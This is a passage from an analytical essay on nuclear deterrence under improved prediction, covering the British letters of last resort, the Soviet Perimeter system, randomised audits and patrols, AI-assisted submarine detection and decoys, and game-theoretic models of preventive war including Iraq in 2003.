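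Lewis's argument holds up fairly well against a good predictor, because it depends on what the defender's leader would not know. An attacker might predict her reasoning exactly and still conclude that she might well strike back. But Lewis also relied on the enemy being unable to tell whether an angry leader would go beyond her plans, and a good enough predictor could tell. His argument applies better to a superpower than to a country with a single armed submarine at sea, which would have little chance of disarming a large attacker.

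### Dupuy on a future that is already fixed

In *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy questions the conception of time behind the argument. In backward induction, the future is open. The attacker imagines attacking, asks what the leader would do next, and then chooses. Dupuy contrasts this with what he calls projected time, in which whatever happens could not have failed to happen. People treat the future as fixed and react to it, and their reactions must bring about that same future, much like a public forecast that remains correct after a country has reacted to it.

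Nuclear deterrence cannot rest on a forecast of either war or permanent peace. If everyone foresees a nuclear war and therefore avoids it, the forecast was wrong. If everyone foresees permanent peace, war is impossible in projected time, so the prospect of it deters nobody. Dupuy's solution is a future in which catastrophe keeps a small weight, as an accident that nobody chooses. The weapons then deter simply by existing, without anyone having to intend retaliation, which is known as existential deterrence. *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Dupuy, 2021) argues that only this theory can preserve some of the rationality of nuclear deterrence, but that it also shows deterrence to be "an ethical abomination".

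Someone who rejects Dupuy's view of time can reach a similar conclusion about deterrence. In the earlier example, an attacker that saw a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe it could not control would have reason to hold back, whether or not the future was fixed.

### The prime minister's letters

A defender can bluff about its willingness to retaliate, have a leader who really would retaliate, or arrange for retaliation to follow without any further decision. An adversary that predicts accurately will see through the bluff, but a leader's real willingness to retaliate should deter it, and so should automatic retaliation if it knows about the arrangement.

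Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a British prime minister is determined to retaliate after a nuclear attack or only appears to be. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, letting the commander decide and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

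A prime minister could therefore promise retaliation in public and forbid it in the letter, and nobody would find out unless the attack came. In 2016 Theresa May told Parliament that she was prepared to authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, but a prime minister who was bluffing would have said the same. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said that he would not use nuclear weapons. His statement was more informative, because a politician who would retaliate has little reason to deny it. Others spoke more freely after leaving office. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said that he would have retaliated if necessary. Denis Healey, one of the ministers chosen to make the decision if Harold Wilson was killed, said that he would not have.

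An attacker would have to predict what the prime minister wrote, soon after taking office, about a situation that no one has experienced. It could study the prime minister's speeches but would have no earlier letters to learn from. Suppose it concludes with 95 per cent confidence that the letter forbids retaliation. If the remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the letter orders retaliation, that is five times the threshold in the earlier example, so the attacker should still hold back.

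Vorobej's leader would reconsider after the attack, and the letter also prevents the prime minister from doing that. But the submarine's commander must then act on the letter, and may reconsider too. The commander might know even less than Lewis's president about what was left of the country. One of the checks before opening the letter is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

### Perimeter and the cost of removing the choice

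Brams and Kilgour argued that Gauthier's original calculation makes sense only if earlier commitments ensure that the leader's threats will be carried out. Kavka noted that a defender could ensure this by handing control to people known to want revenge, or to machines programmed to retaliate.

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, a system often called Dead Hand in the West, which entered service in 1985. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. By most accounts, senior officials had to switch it on during a crisis. If its seismic, light and radiation sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and it had lost contact with the General Staff, a small crew in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch command rockets. These would fly over the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving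 missiles. Accounts differ on how much discretion the crew had. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

The Soviet Perimeter system made the leader's character matter less. An attacker certain that the leader would not retaliate would still have had to predict whether he would switch the system on before the attack and what its crew would do. Switching it on was also easier to justify than retaliating, because at that point retaliation was only a possibility.

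The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. A system cannot deter an attacker who does not know about it, and a forecast based on Soviet leaders' personalities would not have included it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later gave another reason for building it. Leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait after a warning, instead of launching at once in response to what might be a false alarm.

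The greatest danger of removing the choice is an accident. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no attack. A machine that launched on such a warning would have started a nuclear war. Perimeter's conditions were stricter because they required actual explosions and a loss of contact, but an accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure might have met both.

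Suppose a country whose leader is known to be reluctant to retaliate faces a 0.3 per cent chance of nuclear attack each year, and a machine that retaliates automatically would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. The machine would make nuclear war less likely only if its chance of launching by mistake were below 0.2 per cent a year. At 0.2 per cent, the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years is nearly 10 per cent. It would take about 1,500 years of faultless operation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.2 per cent. If rivals became better at predicting leaders, a country with a reluctant leader would have more reason to automate retaliation, but the risk of a mistaken launch would not fall.

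A machine would also retaliate when Lewis's leader might decide not to, for example if the attack was itself an accident or the attacker offered a ceasefire. The government can reduce these dangers by letting someone stop the launch, but a predictor may then foresee that this person would stop it.

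## Chance and concealment as defences against prediction

A party that does not want others to foresee its choice can leave the choice to chance. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one that knows the odds. But an opponent that could foresee each move would win every round.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* uses this game to distinguish two kinds of prediction. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyse it first. In pure-strategy simulation, she learns which move it will make, as she could with Bobble's AI. In mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only the probability of each move, because the robot uses randomness she cannot predict.

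The timing of a random draw affects how well it defends against prediction. Bob could send a robot that draws its move during the game, or he could make the draw himself and send a robot that can only play rock, only paper or only scissors. The odds of each move are the same either way. But with mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns nothing useful about the first robot, while she learns exactly which move the second will play. Similarly, a general who rolls a die in the evening and writes out his orders gives a spy a plan to read overnight. He can avoid this by rolling at dawn, when the enemy has no time to respond.

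The die is useful because people randomise badly without one. When people make up a series of coin tosses, they tend to switch too often and avoid long runs. About three-quarters of real 20-toss series contain a run of four or more identical results. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player repeats the last move only one time in five, and otherwise picks equally between the other two. An opponent who notices can play the move that the player's last move beats, and so win 40 per cent of rounds and lose 20 per cent. A habit like this shows up only over many rounds, so it is a bigger problem for patrols and inspections than for a leader's one-off decisions.

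### Audits by lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Auditors visited those selected and examined how they had spent federal money in previous years. A mayor deciding whether to steal could not find out whether auditors would come, because the draw had not yet taken place.

A few random inspections can deter many people, but only if the penalty is large enough for a small risk of it to outweigh the gain. Suppose auditors can visit 10 of 100 towns, and each mayor could steal $100,000. If the mayors know the schedule, the 90 who are not on it can steal safely. If a lottery picks the towns, each mayor faces a 10 per cent chance of an audit, which is enough to deter all 100 if being caught costs more than $1 million. If being caught costs only $500,000, the lottery deters nobody, whereas a published schedule would at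 least deter the 10 mayors on it.

Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption in a Brazilian municipality by about 8 per cent. They compared municipalities that had been audited before with ones that had not, so the estimate reflects the effect of an actual audit more than the effect of the risk of an audit, which every mayor faced.

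A pure lottery also wastes visits on towns that nobody suspects. Auditors could make suspected towns more likely to be selected while leaving every town some risk. A mayor who knew the exact odds would still not know whether his town would be audited.

### Trusting someone whose odds are known

Chance protects Bob against an opponent, but it can make it harder for Alice to trust him when he wants her to. In the paper's main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If the robot cooperates, it makes a profit of $40,000, which they split equally. If it defects, it keeps her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate.

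If that probability is *p*, lending the money is worth, in thousands of dollars,

20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100

to Alice, which is zero when *p* is 5/6, or about 83.3 per cent. Alice would need 85 per cent to earn back her fee as well. But she has already paid the fee when she sees the result, so she will lend to any robot that cooperates at least five times in six. Bob therefore has no reason to send a more honest one. At 5/6 he makes about $33,300 on average, compared with $20,000 from a robot that always cooperates, while Alice breaks even on the loan and loses her fee.

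Alice can foresee this, so she does not spend resources on the simulation. Bob then has no reason to be honest, and she walks away, as she would if simulation were impossible. When simulation reveals the actual move, as in the example with Bobble, both sides can gain from it.

The result changes if Alice can trust Bob partially. She might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. A robot that cooperates then earns each of them only $10,000, and a robot that defects can take only $25,000. The robot cannot tell which arrangement she has chosen. Full trust is now the better choice only if

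20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) ≥ 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be at least 15/17, or about 88.2 per cent. If Bob sends a robot that cooperates five times in six and Alice simulates it, she gives it only partial trust and he averages $12,500. With a robot at 15/17, she trusts it fully and he averages about $29,400.

At 15/17, Alice makes about $5,900 before the fee, so simulation can be worth paying for. In equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise partially trusts the robot. She gains about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing if she walked away. If the fee fell, Bob would send the defecting robot less often.

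Partial trust helps because it gives Alice a good alternative to trusting Bob fully. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves that learning Bob's odds cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players if Bob sees Alice's choice before he acts. He can then plan to treat her badly after every choice except the one he wants, and just well enough after that one to make it acceptable, which leaves her no gain to cover the fee for learning his odds.

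One ally may often have to send troops before it knows whether the other will follow. If everyone knows the second ally's odds of helping, it can be just reliable enough to be worth relying on and keep most of the benefit for itself. The first ally has a better chance of benefiting from the alliance if it can send a smaller force without the second knowing.

Sometimes both sides do better when a simulation reveals only the probability of each choice. In the start-up example, the partner declined because a full simulation would have revealed her four-letter password. If she draws the password at random and the simulation shows only that every combination is equally likely, she can safely accept.

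### The threat that leaves something to chance

A state can make Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" by, for example, sending its warships close to the other side's. Schelling wrote, in a line Powell quotes, that the participants in a crisis are "not fully in control of events".

The earlier attacker, with 10 to gain and 1,000 to lose, breaks even at a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. Suppose it predicts with complete accuracy that the defender's leader would never order retaliation, but also knows that the confrontation carries a 2 per cent risk of accidental war. Its expected loss is still 20, twice the possible gain, because knowing the risk of an accident does not reduce it.

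A leader could not get the same effect by promising to roll a hundred-sided die after an attack and retaliate if it showed a 1 or a 2. An attacker that predicted her well would expect her to ignore the die, so a random threat has to be frightening without depending on anyone to carry it out. The defender of the two passes needs no unusual resolve to follow the die, because guarding either pass is equally good against an attacker using its best odds.

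The risk also has to come from something the attacker cannot foresee. Much of what outsiders call chance in a crisis is the behaviour of people under stress, such as the officers aboard the submarine B-59. Suppose that officers who might overreact account for 1.5 percentage points of the 2 per cent risk, and equipment failures for the other 0.5. An attacker that could predict whether an officer would overreact would go ahead in the 98.5 per cent of crises where none would, because the remaining risk would be only about 0.5 per cent, and would stay out of the others. Better prediction of people would therefore weaken these threats without removing them.

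The defender runs the same risk as the attacker, which limits how much danger it can create. If the highest risk of disaster it will accept (its resolve, in Powell's sense) is 10 per cent, it can outlast an attacker that stops at 1 per cent. If its resolve is only 0.5 per cent, a predictor will know that it would back down first, so chance cannot protect it.

Powell says that in Schelling's model neither side wants to raise the danger but each may want even less to back down, and that critics who took Schelling to mean that leaders enjoy running risks misread it. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of this, and deliberately used that risk to influence Moscow.

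### Finding three submarines

Governments protect their second-strike forces partly by concealing where they are. A submarine captain can vary his patrols at random, but he also has to avoid detection. Suppose a submarine could be in any of 100 areas and an enemy can search ten of them thoroughly. If the captain is equally likely to choose any area, the enemy finds him 10 per cent of the time. If habit takes him to one of the same ten areas on half his patrols, an enemy that knows which ten can search those and find him half the time with the same equipment.

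Suppose a country has three submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all three 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, of the time, and at least one survives 27.1 per cent of the time. If the attacker relies on a single method that finds all of them or none, at least one survives only 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how quickly the defender's protection shrinks in each case.

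| Chance of finding each submarine | At least one survives, independent detections | At least one survives, all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.1% | 10% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 5% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 1% |

The all-or-none case could arise if the attacker broke into the network the country used to communicate with its submarines, or stole a list of their patrol routes. More submarines of the same kind would not help much, but mobile missiles on land might, because the attacker would need a different way to find them.

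Even a 10 per cent chance of survival is ten times the 1 per cent threshold, but retaliation also depends on someone being willing to fire a surviving submarine's missiles. Suppose the attacker has studied the country's leader and puts the chance of that at only 5 per cent. If detections are independent, the risk of retaliation is 5 per cent of 27.1 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent, which should still deter. If a single method finds either all the submarines or none, the risk is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, and the attacker might go ahead. Uncertainty about either the leader or the submarines can make up for a lack of uncertainty about the other, so concealment becomes more important as a rival gets better at predicting the leader.

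### The case that hiding is getting harder

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that technology is undermining the ways states have protected their nuclear weapons. States have put missiles in hardened silos, hidden or moved them, and built more than they needed. They say a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

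They think that a plausible strike could now eliminate even 200 silos. If each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing one at each silo would leave about 20 standing. Firing three at each would have an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all, if each warhead's success were independent of the others'. Anything that made all the warheads miss together, such as a guidance error, would leave far more standing.

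Lieber and Press also think concealment is becoming less effective. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data faster. Even during the Cold War, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment. According to the Belfer Center brief, the strongest countries are likely to keep their forces secure, while weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle to do so.

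China's submarines illustrate the problem. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* says that they are much noisier than American and Russian ones, and that China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times. In a crisis, the United States and its allies could probably confine the missile submarines to protected waters near China, from which their missiles could not reach most of the American mainland. China would then have to rely mainly on its mobile missiles.

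More recent work gives AI a larger role. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of very large amounts of data, may expose even moving missiles and submarines. It points out that Britain and France have kept small arsenals because they only needed enough surviving weapons to get through Moscow's missile defences. Both would have to reconsider if they could no longer count on those weapons surviving. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility of AI revealing submarines in a "transparent ocean" and locating every mobile launcher. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI might make a disarming strike feasible.

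Such a lead could matter even if it did not let a state destroy all of a rival's weapons. Powell argued in 2003 that an American missile defence would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely unless the defence was extremely effective. With some protection, the United States would press its interests harder in a crisis and so run more risk. A state that could destroy most of a rival's weapons might behave in the same way.

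### Why detection may not be enough

The political scientist Horowitz is more doubtful in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). An attacker that knows where mobile launchers are still has to track them all over a large country at the same time, pass their positions to its own forces and hit them before they move. A launcher travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes.

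An attacker that could predict the driver's route would depend less on constant tracking, because it could aim at where the launcher was going to be. The crew can prevent this by choosing turns at random. If the launcher could then be in any of eight equally likely places when the warhead arrives, and they are too far apart for one warhead to cover two, the attacker needs eight warheads instead of one. The crew should make each choice as late as possible, for the same reason that the general should roll his die at dawn.

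The sea also makes submarines hard to find. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described how AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, from devices that detect disturbances in the earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar used to search for wakes on the surface. But radar hardly penetrates seawater, and the sounds that travel far are low and easily distorted. Submarines are so quiet that two have occasionally collided because neither detected the other.

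Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that underwater drones could watch enough of the ocean. Most can't stay out for long or communicate far without being detected, and a rival could sabotage sensors placed near its own coast. Horowitz adds that even covering the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

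These objections concern what is possible now and in the near future. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years. His estimate assumes that defenders have time to respond to each new method of detection. But one side can get ahead for a while, as the United States did when it trailed Soviet submarines. It succeeded partly because those submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Faster progress in AI could give one side another temporary lead, but to use it, a state would have to find every mobile launcher as well as every submarine, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's count.

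### Decoys and false information

The side that is hiding can use AI too. Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it does not make retaliatory forces vulnerable. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", improving deception more than battlefield awareness. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that states threatened by new technologies might use the same technologies to restore the balance, but that it is not yet clear how.

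A navy can create a decoy by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In 2025, Chinese naval researchers claimed that their AI could tell real submarines from such decoys 92.2 per cent of the time, EurAsian Times reported. They had tested it on data from torpedo ranges, where conditions may be easier than in a war.

Suppose the figure holds at sea for both real submarines and decoys, and an attacker hears 20 contacts, one of them real. On average, the system labels 2.4 of them as submarines. Each of those has a 38 per cent chance of being the real one, and 7.8 per cent of the time the real one is not among them. The attacker could fire at all 20 instead, so decoys protect best when they are much cheaper than the weapons needed to destroy them.

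A decoy can also be too convincing. If a country has three submarines at sea and its rival has tracked two of them and a decoy, the rival may believe it has found all three and attack. The surviving submarine could retaliate, but deterrence would already have failed. A defender therefore has reason to reveal that it uses decoys while hiding which sonar contacts are decoys.

False information can defeat spies in the same way. The economist John Q argues in *Gentlemen don't read other gentlemen's mail, yet again* (2023) that if a defender can easily produce misleading reports, spies are useless even when their information is correct. Suppose the attacker at the two passes hears that the guards are in the north. If the defender spreads such reports equally often whether the guards are there or not, the attacker should still believe there is a two in three chance that they are there, as it did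 before.

His argument depends on lies being easy to tell. He makes an exception for codebreaking in wartime, because an army sends so many real messages that it cannot easily fake them all. In the comments, readers raised the further exception of a state preparing an invasion, which cannot move and supply its troops without leaving evidence. One reader also asked how a state could deter anyone with secret defences. Missile submarines avoid that problem because a government can show that it has them without showing where they are.

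The evidence a predictor uses to judge a leader is often easier to fake than an army's movements. A government could plant documents, stage disagreements among ministers or give way in minor disputes to skew a rival's model of how the government would behave in a major one. But a leader who deceives a rival about her willingness to fight may provoke the attack she wants to prevent. Hiding a submarine's position carries much less of this risk, because the rival can know that the submarine exists and still be unable to destroy it.

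Attackers can also interfere with AI systems directly. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that attacks that disrupt or manipulate military AI could undermine strategic stability, and that researchers have paid little attention to this. A defender that corrupted an enemy's tracking system might make the system miss a submarine, or make the enemy think it had found every submarine. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that American officials already expect AI to make information less trustworthy.

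### Confidence in surviving an attack

Horowitz puts great weight on how confident states are that their own forces would survive. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can be slow and cautious in adopting AI for nuclear operations, while one that fears losing everything in a first strike has more reason to let local commanders launch without further orders, to launch on warning of an attack or to automate part of its response. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find automation more tempting than the United States does. He also notes Russia's interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, though whether a working version exists is disputed.

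Horowitz acknowledges that hardly any direct evidence exists yet, because militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear operations. He expects the greatest danger early on, when people tend to trust a new technology more than its performance justifies. A government might then take risks in a crisis because it overestimates its ability to track the other side's weapons.

Its rival might overestimate that ability too. In 2025, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that a study led by an engineer at a Chinese helicopter institute described an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggested that such claims might be psychological warfare. If three submarines each had an independent 5 per cent chance of escape, at least one would get away about 14 per cent of the time, which should still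 deter the attacker in the earlier example. But the submarines' owner cannot inspect the Chinese system, and may put its other missiles on higher alert if it believes its submarines are no longer safe.

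## Preventive attack when intelligence is good but not perfect

A government that expects a rival's new tracking system to expose its submarines in a few years could put its other missiles on alert, or it could attack before the system is ready. That would be a preventive attack, made now because the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later. A government could launch such an attack without misjudging its rival, and it may have more reason to fight if it foresees its own decline more clearly.

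### A rival that cannot promise restraint

Suppose two states, A and B, share the yearly income of a province, and a war would permanently reduce that income by 20 per cent. B would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but both sides know that B's chance will fall to 30 per cent from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the yearly income to B. From next year, fighting will be worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to A. A will then accept no less than that, so B can keep at most 0.44. Even if A let B have the whole income this year, B would do better by attacking now if it valued each year's income at least 93 per cent as much as the previous year's.

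Both states would prefer splitting the income equally for ever to a war today, which is worth 0.48 to B and 0.32 to A. But once A is stronger it can insist on 0.56, and no higher authority can hold it to a promise to split equally. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

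Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for states that care a great deal about the future. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and B's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ, B attacks when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

In the example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.2. If war destroyed half the income or more, no fall in B's chances would be large enough to make it attack.

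Uncertainty can prevent war here. If A does not grow stronger, B can keep 0.68, because a war will be worth only 0.32 to A. If B thinks A is as likely as not to rise, it expects to keep 0.56 on average, so it waits. It attacks only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that A will rise. A government that could predict which of its rivals would rise would attack only those, including some that a less well-informed government would not have attacked.

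Learning more about a rival's aims can have the same effect. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler because they did not know how much would satisfy him. Powell argues that after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became increasingly sure that they faced someone they were unwilling to satisfy, and readier to fight. In most models of war through ignorance, Britain would instead have conceded enough if it had known what he wanted.

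Germany's fears before the First World War are a more typical case of preventive thinking. Its leaders expected Russian military power to keep growing, and they worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

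A rising state can sometimes avoid such an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of compensation this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. This is harder when the new strength comes from general economic growth. If it would come from a particular weapon instead, a rival may be able to deter the state from building it by threatening to attack, but the threat works only if the rival can tell whether the state is building the weapon.

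### A weak state that may be building a bomb

In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) analyse this situation as a game. A weak state first decides in secret whether to build a nuclear bomb. If it does not build one, it can prove this by opening its facilities to inspectors. If it refuses inspection, the strong state's intelligence system reports either "bomb" or "no bomb". Both states know the probability that the report is correct, which is called the system's precision and is between one half and one. The strong state then decides whether to attack, and an attack always destroys the bomb if there is one.

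The payoffs below come from the paper's numerical example, with the weak state's first.

| | Strong state attacks | Strong state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state builds | 0, 0.7 | 1, 0 |
| Weak state does not build and refuses inspection | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15, 1 |

The weak state wants the bomb badly and values being left alone without one only slightly more than being attacked. The strong state would rather attack a state that has no bomb than leave a bomb in place. If the weak state opens itself to inspection, the strong state gets a payoff of 1 and the weak state gets 0.15 minus the harm inspection does to it. This harm is small for some weak states and so large for others that they would rather suffer an attack.

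If the strong state always attacked states that refused inspection, none of them would build, so it would have no reason to attack. If it never attacked, all of them would build. So in equilibrium, neither side's behaviour is certain. The next table applies the paper's formulas to three levels of precision.

| Among states that refuse inspection | 60% precision | 80% precision | 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
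| Chance that the state builds | 63% | 82% | 6% |
| Chance of attack after a "bomb" report | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of attack after a "no bomb" report | 73% | 38% | 0% |
| Chance of attack on a state that built nothing | 84% | 50% | 4% |

At 95 per cent precision, the strong state never attacks after a "no bomb" report, and it sometimes holds back even after a "bomb" report. A state that builds will probably be caught, so few try. Because bombs are rare, only 53 per cent of "bomb" reports are true. With these payoffs, a 53 per cent chance of a bomb makes attacking and holding back equally good for the strong state.

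When intelligence is 80 per cent accurate, the strong state attacks after every "bomb" report and after more than a third of "no bomb" reports. It may therefore attack a state that built nothing and was correctly reported to have no bomb. To see why, suppose the strong state trusted every "no bomb" report. A state that built a bomb would escape attack one time in five, for an average payoff of 0.2, while a state that did not build would average only 0.14. Every state that refused inspection would then build, and the "no bomb" reports would all be wrong.

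So the strong state has to attack after some "no bomb" reports to make building less tempting. It is willing to do so because it cannot tell a correct report from a mistaken one. When 82 per cent of these states build, a state reported to have no bomb still has a 53 per cent chance of having one. This again leaves the strong state indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and its attacks hit states without a bomb as well as states with one.

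The critical precision is the level at which trusting every "no bomb" report stops making it worthwhile to build. If *w* is the weak state's payoff from being left alone without a bomb and *r* its payoff from being attacked without one, the critical precision is

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *w*).

For the example this is about 86 per cent, although the paper prints 81.8 per cent, apparently by mistake. If *w* + *r* exceeds 1, the critical precision is below one half, and the strong state behaves cautiously however poor its intelligence is.

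More accurate intelligence thus makes the strong state less eager to attack, both below and above the critical precision of 86 per cent. As precision rises towards that level, the share of weak states that build a bomb rises to 87 per cent. A "no bomb" report from a better system is stronger evidence, so the strong state can remain in doubt after one only if more weak states are building. Just above the critical precision, the share drops to 16 per cent. A government that thought its system was 90 per cent accurate when it was really 80 per cent accurate could therefore trust "no bomb" reports that it ought to doubt.

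### Inspections, leaks and secret accuracy

The weak state also gains when its enemy has better intelligence. Its average payoff in the example rises from 0.125 at 80 per cent precision to 0.148 at 95 per cent, because attacks become less likely. Jelnov and colleagues point out that the weak state might even want to leak information to the strong one. Similarly, the small state benefits when its rival can see its fortifications.

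Better intelligence can reduce inspections, however. In the example, a state that loses little from inspection gets 0.135 by opening its facilities. Refusing gives it 0.125 when the strong state's precision is 80 per cent and 0.148 when it is 95 per cent, so it admits inspectors at the lower precision and turns them away at the higher. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Iran had fairly little to lose from inspection by 2015, when sanctions were hurting its economy and it agreed to limits on its nuclear programme.

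All this assumes that the weak state knows how good the intelligence is. In *Attacking a nuclear facility* (Ma and Biran, 2023), only the strong state knows. The weak state's behaviour then depends on how accurate it believes the intelligence to be, and more accurate intelligence does not necessarily help it. If it believes the intelligence is very accurate, both sides are less aggressive and conflict is less likely. A state trying to prevent a rival from building a bomb has reason to advertise how good its intelligence is, whereas a predictor in Chicken has reason to hide its foresight. But the state also has reason to exaggerate, so its rival may not believe what it says.

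A weak state might respond by jamming the system. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, found that this backfires. The strong state allows for the jamming by attacking more readily, and the weak state would be better off if it could convincingly give up jamming. They assume that the weak state jams only when it is building, and that successful jamming makes the report no better than a coin toss. With the payoffs above, jamming that works one time in five raises the critical level from 86 to 94 per cent, now measured by the weak state's estimate of the system's accuracy. If jamming works three times in ten, no estimate is high enough.

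The results also depend on the weak state wanting to avoid an attack. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) adds the possibility that the weak state is a "provocateur", which has no bomb and hopes for an unjustified attack that will win it sympathy. The strong state cannot tell a provocateur from an ordinary state that fears attack. In one version of the game, an ordinary state either builds a bomb or opens its facilities, so an ordinary state that refuses inspection has certainly built one. When the strong state thinks provocateurs are rare, a refusal is such strong evidence of a bomb that the strong state may attack a provocateur even after a nearly perfect intelligence system has correctly reported no bomb.

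### Iraq in 2003

The standard case of a mistaken preventive war is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that such a war can follow from rational choices. If everyone can see a state's military investments, the threat of a preventive war deters it from making a dangerous one, and peace prevails. But a state that can hide its investments may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

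A strong state may need little evidence to justify a preventive attack, as an invented example shows. If a preventive war would do it 20 units of harm and a rival's bomb would do it 200, a 10 per cent chance of a bomb is enough to justify attacking. If the state initially thinks there is an even chance, a "no bomb" report that is 80 per cent reliable lowers this only to 20 per cent, which still justifies an attack. Iraq could not prove that it had no programme with the certainty needed to remove this justification, and it could not bind itself never to start one.

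Debs and Monteiro offered this as an alternative to the common view that misperception and other irrational behaviour caused the war. In a reply in The Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake said their model's key innovation was the delay between investing in a weapon and being able to use it. During that delay, the investing state is in danger but not yet stronger.

According to Jelnov and colleagues, Saddam Hussein did not clear himself because he thought admitting he had no such weapons would weaken him at home and in the Arab world, and might encourage Iran or Israel to attack. He also expected his regime to survive any conflict with the Americans. In the paper's terms, he was a ruler with a high cost of inspection.

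Iraq is weaker evidence for Debs and Monteiro's most striking result, in which the strong state attacks after a correct "no bomb" report. American intelligence on Iraq's weapons was faulty, so the invasion did not follow such a report. They call Iraq arguably such a case, but they conclude only that the United States might have attacked even if its intelligence had indicated that there were no weapons. They also cite strong evidence that Saddam did not believe the Americans would invade, even at the last moment. In their model, the weak state knows how likely an attack is, so their explanation of war does not depend on the kind of mistake Saddam seems to have made.

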